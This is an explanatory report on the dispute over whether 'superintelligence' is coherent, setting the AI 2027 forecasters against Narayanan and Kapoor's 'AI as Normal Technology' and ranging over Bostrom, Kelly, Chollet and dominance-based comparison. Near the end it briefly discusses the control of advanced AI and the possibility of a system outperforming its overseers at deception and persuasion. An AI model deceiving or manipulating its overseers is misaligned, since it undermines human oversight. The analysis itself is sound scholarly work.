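# Forecasters' replies to the claim that superintelligence is an incoherent concept

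## The two sides and the terms of the dispute

Superintelligence, or ASI, usually means an AI system far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most arguments about it concern when it might arrive and whether people could control it. But some critics hold that the word has no clear meaning, so nobody can sensibly ask when superintelligence will come. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, made this objection in a widely read essay on the future of AI. A group of forecasters who expect superintelligence soon and think the word is clear enough to use replied that summer.

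### Two publications of April 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), released on 3 April, is a story, with dates, of how AI might overtake people within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Eli Lifland tops the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. This report calls these five "the forecasters". Their story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds its AI models above all to speed up AI research. This process, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems,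 is called recursive self-improvement. During 2027 OpenBrain's systems go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to "eclipsing all humans at all tasks", and the story then splits into two endings, a race and a slowdown. The forecasters expect superhuman AI to have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had, but they do not claim to know the year it will arrive. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

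Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) gave a very different account on 15 April in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, sums up their thesis as the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this normal-technology view as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat the technology. They expect large effects, but over decades, because inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them each take time. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, so even very fast progress in the laboratory would change society gradually. They expect people and organisations to keep control,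 and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They add in a parenthesis that this future contains advanced AI but not "superintelligent" AI, a notion they regard as "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

### The exchange since then

The two publications came out twelve days apart by coincidence. Narayanan and Kapoor had timed theirs to a symposium, and neither text is a reply to the other. The direct exchange began with recorded debates between Kokotajlo and Kapoor, Kokotajlo and Narayanan, and Lifland and Kapoor. The Limitless Podcast, which hosted Kokotajlo and Narayanan, billed their meeting as a debate on the "crux of capability vs. power".

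Alexander's written reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, links to all three debates, so it came after them. It dates from the summer of 2025. He mentions starting work on it two days after the chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", which happened that July, and Narayanan and Kapoor had read it by 9 September. He writes as "we", for the whole group, and argues against six theses that he finds in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible".

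On 9 September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and explained why they would not answer Alexander point by point. They thought he had mostly talked past them. Their best example was his discussion of whether AI could far exceed people at prediction or persuasion. After reading it several times, they still could not work out exactly where the two sides agreed and disagreed.

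The two sides made more progress by working together than by rebutting each other. In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop whose participants tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, could not. Carlini then brought together Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor to write a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published on 12 November 2025. Alexander and Dean are not among its named writers. The essay mostly uses "strong AGI" instead of "superintelligence". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI at about the human level. The six writers use "strong AGI" to mean AI that does virtually everything people can do, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. Changing the term made it easier for them to agree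 on wording, but it does not show that Narayanan and Kapoor had come to accept the concept of superintelligence.

Since then Narayanan and Kapoor have mostly applied their framework to particular fields, such as legal services in February 2026 and software engineering in June, and are turning the original essay into a book planned for 2027. Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct and useful unless and until there is a discontinuity in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul on 9 July. He also explained why he was "not losing sleep" over recursive self-improvement. On the other side, Lifland discussed the scenario at length in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview of 3 August, and described it as a trade-off, as plausible as its authors could make it at that level of detail.

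### Bostrom's definition and the line of species

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* contrasts this idea with the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, which far surpasses people in restricted applications but falls far below them elsewhere. A chess program is a savant, and the words "virtually all" exclude it from Bostrom's definition.

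Bostrom's definition leaves open how large a lead counts as "greatly" and which domains are of interest, but it does not mention a common scale. Taken literally, it requires a comparison in each domain, and these comparisons can be made without combining the results into a single score.

The idea of a single scale comes from a picture that often accompanies the definition. It places species along one line of intelligence, with simple animals at the near end, apes further on, humans a little beyond the apes, and future AI far beyond humans. People usually use it to argue that a modest lead in intelligence gave humans control over the fate of chimpanzees, so a far larger lead would give AI control over the fate of humans. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this picture, arguing that intelligence has no single scale, least of all between species, and that power, not intelligence, decides what a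 technology does. It is less clear whether their objection also applies to Bostrom's definition, because a critic can refute the picture without refuting a comparison by domains.

A third, much looser use spread in September 2026. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he now said "super intelligence" where others said AI. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) describes this as a rebranding of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems of the day. Superintelligence in Trump's sense already exists, but neither the forecasters nor their critics use the word that way.

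### Meaningless, impossible or distant

People who doubt superintelligence may be making any of three claims, and they often slide between them.

- The concept is *meaningless*. Nobody has said what would make a system superintelligent, so no observation could show that one is. A question such as "which is bigger, Tuesday or the colour green?" fails in this way: more measurement would not help.
- Superintelligence is *impossible*. The concept has a clear meaning, and nothing could satisfy it. "The largest prime number" is a perfectly intelligible phrase, and a short proof shows that there is no such number.
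- Superintelligence is *distant*. Something could satisfy the concept, but not soon. Most people would put a crewed flight to another star in this class.

The claims that superintelligence is meaningless, impossible or far off each need a different kind of support. To answer the charge of meaninglessness, a defender has to define the term and explain how anyone would tell whether a system meets the definition. A steep curve of test scores doesn't answer it, since the critic's complaint is that nobody knows what the scores add up to. Whether superintelligence is possible depends on facts about limits, such as how predictable elections are and how close the best human forecasters already come to that limit. How far off it is depends on trends and bottlenecks. Asterisk records that between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median date for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030, Lifland his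 from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen his from 2031 to 2033. These revisions concern how far off the technology is and have no bearing on what "superintelligence" means.

Narayanan and Kapoor make claims of all three kinds. Their remark about incoherence is a claim about meaning. Their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events is a claim about limits, because it makes sense only if the two can be compared. They also expect transformation to take decades, but decline to say what might follow the world they describe. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* combines the claims about meaning and limits when it calls superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". This can be read as a consistent argument that loose definitions have no clear meaning, and that any definition strict enough to have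 one describes something that cannot exist. A defender would then have to find a clear definition of something that could exist.

In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander separates the claim that superintelligence is meaningless from the claims that it is "meaningful but impossible" and that it is a long way off. In the section on long timelines, he complains that he could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to a date. He guesses from their comparison with industrialisation and electrification that they have 50 to 100 years in mind, but says the figure is his own.

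This report covers the claim that the concept of superintelligence is meaningless. It discusses claims that superintelligence is impossible or far off only where an argument about meaning depends on them.

The two sides also disagree about how much depends on the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor count the rejection of superintelligence among the "basic premises" that a reader must accept before their arguments about the economy and safety can start. Alexander is "not sure how much of a crux this is", because Narayanan and Kapoor eventually discuss some sort of dangerously capable system. He thinks the main disagreement is over recursive self-improvement, but he still answers the charge of incoherence because he thinks the charge obscures more than it clarifies.

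### Terms

An *operational definition* specifies what observation would show that a term applies. For example, "fever is a body temperature above 38°C" is an operational definition, but "fever is when the body is out of balance" is not. Much of the dispute is about whether "superintelligence" can have an operational definition that people who use the term would still recognise as what they meant.

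One system has *dominance* over another when it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. Judging dominance doesn't require deciding how much skill at chess is worth compared with skill at translation, but neither system is dominant if each does better on some task. A system with a *jagged profile* is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, so neither it nor people are dominant. Agent-1, an early model in the forecasters' story, has such a profile. It knows more facts than any human but does badly at video games it hasn't played before. A *general factor* is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many different tests. If people who do well at vocabulary also tend to do well at arithmetic and puzzles, one number per person captures much of the pattern, but never all of it.

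Other terms concern measurement. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, and *construct validity* is whether a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most existing benchmarks have poor construct validity. For example, a system might solve the programming problems in a well-known benchmark at a superhuman level and still be unable to replace a software engineer. The *harness* is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions while it works, so a score reflects both the model and its harness.

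For this reason, this report uses *capability* only to mean what a system can do on a task under stated conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from *power*, the ability to modify one's environment. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" that have clouded people's reasoning about advanced AI, and propose reasoning about capability and power instead.

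## Why Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence incoherent

Narayanan and Kapoor argue briefly against the concept in Part II of *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In a note to readers, they say that the essay is meant to state a worldview rather than defend a proposition, and that they have not tried to answer every counterargument. Readers who want the strongest version of the objection therefore have to supply some of the reasoning themselves.

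### From intelligence to power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the popular argument that species lie along a line of intelligence and AI could move unfathomably far along it. In a passage that Alexander quotes in the AI Futures Project reply, they write that intelligence is not well defined, "especially as a comparison between different species". Bats, for example, interpret sonar signals better than people do, as Bostrom himself remarks in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Anyone who ranks people above bats has therefore already decided which abilities count, and has probably picked the ones people are good at. Psychologists comparing people can at least give everyone the same test, but nobody has a test that would be fair to both a bat and a human.

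Narayanan and Kapoor next claim that even if someone settled the list of abilities, intelligence still could not be measured on one dimension. To see why, suppose System A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in planning, while System B scores 50 and 70. If the two abilities count equally, A averages 65 and B averages 60. If planning counts double, A averages about 57 and B about 63, and nothing about the two systems determines which weighting is right.

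People who place systems on a single scale of intelligence sometimes rank them instead by the range of tasks they can do. A chess program then ranks below humans, even though it beats them at chess, because it can do one task and humans can do thousands. But this method requires counting tasks. Arithmetic might count as one task, four, or as many as there are kinds of sum, and the ranking can change depending on the count.

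Narayanan and Kapoor give more weight to a different point, which would hold even if intelligence could be measured perfectly. They think the impact of AI depends on power rather than intelligence, so they look at how technology has changed humanity's power over time. People today can change their surroundings vastly more than people in the Stone Age could, with much the same bodies and brains. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that human intelligence is special because people have mastered tools, including AI, rather than because of biology. They ask whether Alexander thinks they believe a savanna-dweller who travelled to the present could predict elections.

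If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, we learn little about what a system could do to the world by knowing that it is "smarter than humans". We would also need to know what tools, knowledge, money and permissions it and the people around it had. They go further and deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who are using AI.

This is the best part of the objection, but I think the history supports less than it first appears to.

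Human brains barely changed between the Stone Age and today, so a change in brains cannot explain why human power grew. But this does not show that brains contribute little to power, just as testing ten fertilisers on the same soil does not show that soil contributes little to the harvest.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compares the gap between people in 1517 and 2017 with a similar but much larger gap between humans and chimpanzees. Someone from 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. That gap lies in knowledge and tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Humans and chimpanzees, however, have different brains, and Yudkowsky argues that a chimpanzee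 with a good library would still not build an air conditioner. Technology made people more powerful, but something about people themselves explains why they were the ones to accumulate it.

Power is also no easier to put on a single scale than intelligence. It is hard to say whether a central bank or an army is better able to modify its environment, or by how much. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say with confidence, and surely correctly, that humanity's power has grown. They can say this because modern people can do nearly everything that Stone Age people could and much more. If that kind of comparison is good enough for power, they need another reason to reject it for intelligence.

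### AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment

In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor applied the same distinction to AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. They define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly and treat it as intrinsic to a system, whereas power depends on the environment people design around the system. Their example is the account of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. They  
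count the system's ability to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels as capability, but its ability to order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions as power that somebody would have to grant it.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by whether they refer to a system's impact on the world, its internals or its behaviour in controlled settings, and argue that each kind has a fatal flaw. Researchers cannot easily observe internals, and systems keep passing behavioural tests such as the Turing test without having the humanlike internals the tests were meant to detect. Definitions based on behaviour usually rely on benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making a system useful.

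Narayanan and Kapoor's most relevant criticism is of definitions based on impact. OpenAI's 2018 definition describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They agree that such systems would be unquestionably impactful, but call this "a property of the state of the world" rather than of an AI system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They think society should not and will not allow this, so no amount of capability would let AI do the whole job. On this account, AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment, so the same software could qualify as AGI in a country that permits the experiments but not in one that forbids them.

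Any definition of superintelligence that mentions jobs or effects has the same problem. But human researchers need permission too. An unlicensed surgeon may not operate, yet nobody concludes that surgical skill is a property of the state of the world. We can hold the permissions fixed and ask whether a system would do better than a human researcher with the same laboratory, budget and legal rights. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that nobody could run this test convincingly, since they doubt that anyone can simulate the messy complexity of real work. That is a good reason to distrust tests before release, and it limits what people can find out, but the comparison still makes sense.

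Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI will have no moment like the explosion that showed the Manhattan Project had reached its goal. In May they wrote that people could judge only retrospectively whether a system had been AGI. By September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they held that we won't necessarily know "even post facto". The two statements are compatible if hindsight is necessary but may not be enough. They attribute the difficulty partly to the imprecision of the idea of AGI and partly to poor measurement, which they think people can improve. Only the imprecision bears on coherence, because a question can make sense even if nobody can ever answer it, such as how many tyrannosaurs were alive on a particular day.

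### Kelly and Chollet in 2017

In 2017, before the essay appeared, the technology writer Kevin Kelly made a blunter version of the objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his website, The Technium. He complains that Bostrom graphs intelligence as if it were loudness, rising from small animals to geniuses and beyond. If that were right, Kelly says, we should be able to rank parrots, octopuses, horses and gorillas from least to most intelligent, but we have no scientific evidence that such a ranking exists. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

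Kelly offers an alternative picture, which Narayanan and Kapoor's central passage lacks. He imagines a large space of possible minds with the human kind in one corner, and expects AI to develop into many new varieties that are "extra-human" rather than above us. He argues that no single system will beat people at everything, because engineers cannot optimise every dimension at once and specialised minds will therefore always outperform a general-purpose one. He also coins the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading the existing literature and thinking hard, because the answer requires experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly emphasise bottlenecks outside the AI system.

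The argument from trade-offs is weaker than it looks. Trade-offs limit a machine when resources are fixed, but a machine with far more resources can beat many specialised machines at once. A cheap phone today, for example, outperforms the pocket calculators and answering machines of 1980. A general system can also use specialised ones. In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a more competent successor to o3, which OpenAI had just released, and observe that it would be superhuman at chess even if its language model played badly, because it could download and run a chess engine.

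Kelly's argument also undercuts his claim that the definition of superintelligence is meaningless. He predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". To predict this, he has to understand what it would mean for one entity to do everything better, which is very nearly that definition.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in the same year. He argued against the idea that an AI slightly better than people would improve itself until it far surpassed them. In the passages that Yudkowsky quotes in the MIRI reply, Chollet argues that intelligence is always part of a broader system. He says that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and that children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human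 intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor treat capability as intrinsic to a system and say that only power depends on the environment. Chollet goes further and argues that even the ability to solve problems depends on the situation.

Chollet also argues from the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats guessing when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if every possible sequence of coin flips is equally likely, a third head is as likely as a tail after two heads, and every rule for predicting the next flip will be right half the time on average. Chollet infers that general intelligence does not exist, and that we can understand a problem-solving method only with respect to a specific problem.

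Yudkowsky accepts the theorem and denies that it matters, because the real world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. It has patterns, and some methods find more of them than others. He compares several:

- One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. It is the best possible rule for a coin with exactly that bias, and a bad one for most other coins.
- Laplace's rule of succession learns from what it has seen. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next head a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about 67%. Within a couple of hundred flips it does about as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it also copes with a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.
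- A person can notice that the sequence runs heads, tails, tails, over and over, and predict almost every flip. Laplace's rule would settle on one third and stay there.

Each method handles a wider range of environments than the one before, with little loss of performance in the environments that the narrower method handles well. This refutes the claim that generality makes no sense. It does not establish a single scale of intelligence, and it does not answer Kelly's squirrel example, because Yudkowsky compares methods for one kind of task rather than whole minds with different talents.

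### From "no single scale" to "incoherent"

Even if intelligence has no single scale, superintelligence is incoherent only if "more intelligent than" means nothing without such a scale, and that premise is false. Suppose the earlier example also included a System C, which scores 95 in mathematics and 75 in planning. C beats both A and B on every weighting because it is better at each ability. Bostrom's definition requires only comparisons of this kind.

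The objection rules out many loose claims, such as that a system is a thousand times smarter than a person, or that a graph can show when AI will be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. It also rules out any neutral overall ranking of people against a system that is better than them at some things and worse at others. Narayanan and Kapoor described the AI of 2025 as superhuman in many ways and short of a toddler's understanding in others, and they expected transformative effects long before any system was superhuman on all dimensions. If they are right about that timing, a definition of superintelligence that requires superiority on every dimension may be clear but still identify the wrong moment to worry about.

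Narayanan and Kapoor's wording allows a milder reading. They call superintelligence incoherent "as usually conceptualized", and elsewhere in the essay they say they reject certain assumptions that the concept, as commonly understood, needs to be meaningful. Similarly, "the edge of the Earth" makes sense only to someone who assumes that the Earth is flat. On this reading, they have shown that one common conception of superintelligence is mistaken, and their objection would not apply to a definition that doesn't rely on it.

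They also seem willing to make comparisons domain by domain. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for evaluating AI agents, into an early warning system. It would help people identify when agents have crossed capability thresholds for transformative impact in various domains. Although they regard such thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for impact, they evidently consider a threshold in a given domain meaningful.

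### Incoherent or impossible

Narayanan and Kapoor's later statement that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined" makes a fuller argument than their original remark. Either "superintelligent" means higher in a ranking of species by intelligence, which has no clear content, or it means something definite that nothing could satisfy.

The charge of incoherence holds only if people who use the word "superintelligence" depend on the line so much that they would no longer recognise their own concept without it. Some popular uses probably do depend on it that much, but Bostrom's definition, read literally, does not.

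Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that superintelligence is impossible depends on a claim about the limits of performance. In a World Bank talk based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan distinguished computational limits on human ability, as in chess, from intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. The slides give little more than these labels, but the idea is that machines overtook people at chess because people cannot calculate enough moves. More calculation helps less when a task leaves little room for improvement or when progress requires data that only experiments can supply. Narayanan summed up the thesis as "most tasks aren't like chess". He and Kapoor give forecasting elections and persuading people to act against their own interests as examples.

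This argument could be quite effective against Bostrom's definition, which requires a system to *greatly* exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. No system can greatly exceed a competent adult at noughts and crosses, because the adult never loses. If a large share of the domains of interest are like noughts and crosses, no system could meet the definition, however impressive it was elsewhere. But that has to be assessed for each domain, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer a judgement ("we think there are relatively few") rather than a proof, which makes "impossible" a strong word for their conclusion.

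Narayanan and Kapoor do not always call superintelligence incoherent. In AI Snake Oil they define superintelligent AI as systems that far exceed human abilities on any conceivable task. No system could meet that definition, because people can already play noughts and crosses perfectly. Yet they do not dismiss superintelligence there as incoherent or impossible, and instead give reasons to think it unlikely or distant. They doubt that it would follow soon after AGI, because innovation and diffusion happen at human speed and because AI research has bottlenecks, such as the cost of computing and researchers' tendency to herd around popular ideas. They also acknowledge that they could be wrong and that recursive self-improvement might lead to unbounded speedups in AI methods.

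A defender can also weaken the definition, so that a superintelligent system only has to match the best people at tasks where they are already near the limit and far exceed them where there is room for improvement. This definition doesn't need a single scale, and it allows for noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor would then have to show empirically either that the room for improvement is too small to matter or that people with good tools can always achieve the same improvement.

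### A coherent worldview with an incoherent concept

Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, but in the same guide they call *AI 2027* a coherent worldview. Taken strictly, the two statements are hard to reconcile. Most of the later plot of *AI 2027* depends on AI systems becoming better than all humans at all tasks. If that description had no meaning, the plot would be neither consistent nor inconsistent.

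The statements are easier to reconcile if "coherent" means something different in each. Narayanan and Kapoor use "worldview" to mean a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence and predictions that reinforce one another. A worldview can be coherent in this sense and still rest on an assumption that outsiders reject, and they say that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. On this reading, they are calling superintelligence incoherent *given their own assumptions*. That position is reasonable, but it will not persuade a forecaster who doesn't share those assumptions.

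The rest of the guide is harder to reconcile with a belief that superintelligence is strictly impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor write there that human, institutional and political agency makes radically different futures possible, "including AI 2027". In a footnote, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the incoherence of superintelligence a basic premise, while Alexander suspects it may not even be a crux. Their economic argument seems to depend very little on it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the main limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system, in regulation, organisations and the pace of experiments, so a better technical design would not remove them. That could be true even if superintelligence were well defined. In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander answers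 that AI companies could use superintelligence to overcome those bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The two sides disagree here about how far capability can be turned into power, which requires both to understand what sort of system they are discussing.

The safety argument depends more heavily on the premise. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control advanced AI without first aligning it, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. Control would look much harder if a system could far outperform its overseers at planning, deception and persuasion. They need their claim about limits to rule out such a system, because showing that intelligence has no single scale would not make the system any easier to control.

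## Comparisons that need no exact scale

Alexander answers the charge of incoherence in the third section of the AI Futures Project post. He replaces "intelligence" with "size" in Narayanan and Kapoor's remark, so that it becomes a claim that size, especially as a comparison between species, is not well defined, let alone measurable on a one-dimensional scale. Yet everyone agrees that a jumbo jet is larger than a human. Alexander thinks people can compare intelligence without a single scale, just as they compare sizes.

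### Seven proofs that machines cannot be large

The joke comes from *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody dated 1 April. Its nine authors include the physicist Max Tegmark and three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom then directed. The paper gives seven arguments that no machine could be larger than a human, and most copy the form of a familiar objection to superintelligence.

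Their second argument is the closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's. They write that "human-level largeness" could refer to height, volume, weight or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many such measures, and people who predict supersized machines have not picked one. They conclude that any future machine will be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others, as machines are today. They grant in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed humans in "narrow dimensions", much as critics of superintelligence grant that chess programs beat people at chess.

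Several of the other arguments have equally recognisable targets:

- Humans already have "universal largeness". Anyone who wants to be taller can stand on a chair, anyone who wants to be wider can put on a thick sweater, and people have climbed on top of one another to a height of 12 metres. Since human size has no upper limit, no machine could exceed it. The corresponding claim about intelligence is that people with enough time, tools and colleagues can already solve any soluble problem.
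- A human and a machine together are always larger than the machine alone, so serious researchers should work on stilts. Narayanan and Kapoor's denial that AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI has a similar form.
- Biologists cannot fully explain how a fertilised egg grows into an adult, so engineers will never build anything as large as an adult. This mocks the view that nobody can build a mind before scientists understand the brain.
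- There is a deeper sense of "large", as in "larger than life", that no machine could satisfy. Here the target is the objection that a machine without consciousness would not *really* be intelligent, whatever it could do.

The seventh argument combines quantum mechanics, Gödel's incompleteness theorem and some irrelevant integrals, and omits the remaining details as too technical for a general audience. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose had seriously argued from Gödel's theorem that no computer can match the human mind.

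Garfinkel and colleagues also explain why they set out to prove that supersized machines are impossible rather than merely a long way off. Many academics who worry about supersized machines already accept that such machines are probably a long way off, but want to prepare anyway.

The parody gives an argument of the same form with a true premise and a false conclusion. Size has many measures and no official way to combine them, but it doesn't follow that "larger than a human" is meaningless. The same inference must also fail for intelligence, unless the critic can point to a relevant difference between size and intelligence.

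### Why size is an easier case

Size differs from intelligence in at least one relevant way. Length, volume and mass are each well defined, and the purpose usually determines which one matters. Alexander tries to make size look as troublesome as intelligence by asking about a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide, a hot air balloon whose weight might count as negative, and a black hole a millimetre across with the mass of a planet. He says people should ignore these edge cases. But even the snake is less puzzling than it looks. If it is roughly a cylinder, its volume is nearly 8 cubic feet, about three times that of a human. Someone who wants to know whether it will fit through a pipe needs its width, and someone who has to carry it needs its weight, so neither has to settle what "large" means.

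Intelligence has no similar set of agreed measures. Two people who disagree about planning ability may each reject the other's test, whereas they could use the same tape measure on the snake. Critics can also keep adding abilities to the list. If a system beats people at mathematics, planning and translation, a critic may still ask about tact, but few measures of size that people care about remain once one object is longer, wider, taller and heavier than another.

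The parody therefore refutes the argument that intelligence comparisons are meaningless because they lack a single scale. A critic can still object that nobody agrees on which abilities to compare or how to test them. That objection is more modest, because it allows for clear comparisons whenever people do agree on the abilities and the tests.

### Mozart, Einstein and a tree shrew

Alexander distinguishes close comparisons of intelligence from extreme ones. He thinks the question of whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein has no meaningful answer, but that Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew.

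The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, an article on options that resist ranking, notes that a comparison usually involves two items and the respect in which someone compares them. Mozart was a better composer than Einstein and a worse physicist, and comparing them becomes difficult only when someone asks about intelligence as a whole.

A standard test called the small-improvement argument suggests that Mozart and Einstein were not exactly equal in intelligence. If they had been, a Mozart who was very slightly better at arithmetic would have been more intelligent than Einstein, which seems wrong. If neither man was more intelligent than the other either, a single number for each can't represent how they compare, because when two numbers are not equal, one is larger.

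Some philosophers dispute this conclusion, suggesting that there is a true ranking that people are in no position to know, or that the word is merely vague. "Bald" is vague in this way, because some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not help. But a man with no hair is clearly bald. Whichever account is right, Alexander can grant Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that intelligence has no exact scale and still hold that the extreme cases are clear.

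He also claims that these extreme comparisons are useful. He says nobody could make good predictions about Mozart or a tree shrew without knowing that Mozart is smarter. If the world had only ever contained tree shrews and Mozart were due to arrive in a few years, the natural way to describe him would be as more intelligent, and avoiding the word would only make it harder to prepare. Alexander gives Agent-5, an AI from late in the forecasters' story, as an example of a system so far ahead of humans that close comparisons would stop mattering.

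Even Alexander's clearest case, the comparison of Mozart with a tree shrew, depends on a judgement about which abilities are interesting. A tree shrew is probably better than Mozart at judging a leap between branches or finding insects in leaf litter. Alexander is surely right that nobody really wants to argue about whether Mozart is "in some interesting sense" dumber than a tree shrew. In a footnote he notes that different abilities tend to go together, which might support his judgement about which ones are interesting.

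### Dominance

Dominance is a stricter test than Alexander's comparison of extremes. Given a list of tasks that people have agreed on, system A dominates system B if it scores at least as high as B on every task and higher on at least one.

The same ranking holds for any overall index that goes up whenever one score goes up and the rest stay the same, such as a plain average or a weighted average with positive weights. If A dominates B, A must have the higher index. To see why, suppose we replace B's scores with A's, one task at a time. No replacement lowers a score and at least one raises a score, so the index never falls and rises at least once. After the last replacement the index equals A's, so A's index is higher than B's.

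The reverse is also true. If neither system dominates and their scores differ, each is ahead on some task, so putting nearly all the weight on a task where one system leads makes that system the winner. All weighted averages with positive weights therefore agree on a winner exactly when one system dominates the other.

For example, suppose a human scores 60 on each of three tasks, and that two AI systems, X and Y, score as follows:

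| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Equal weights | Weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System X | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 73 |
| System Y | 99 | 95 | 40 | 78 | 51.4 |

X dominates the human and wins under any weights, because its worst score is above 60. Y has the two highest scores in the table but does not dominate the human. It beats the human comfortably with equal weights but loses when the third task counts for 80% of the total. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, so which is more capable overall depends on the weights, as it does for Mozart and Einstein.

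Dominance also has the advantage over an average that it needs only the order of the systems on each task. An average makes sense only if a point on one task is worth a definite number of points on another. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* points out that the dimensions of a concept may be measurable on different types of scale, so this condition can fail even when each score is sound on its own. If one test gives only rankings and another gives times in seconds, dominance can still use both.

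Many ordinary words raise the same problem of combining dimensions. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden study words such as "healthy", which apply on the basis of several underlying dimensions. They compare these dimensions to voters ranking candidates, which lets them use a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow showed that no voting method can always turn people's rankings of three or more candidates into a complete overall ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, such as that no single voter dictates the result. Adapted to dimensions, the theorem suggests that words like "healthier" may be incoherent. One way to avoid this is to accept that some pairs have no ranking, and to rank one thing above another only when it dominates on the underlying dimensions. So the formal theory supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about a complete ranking, but not the further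 claim that no ranking means anything.

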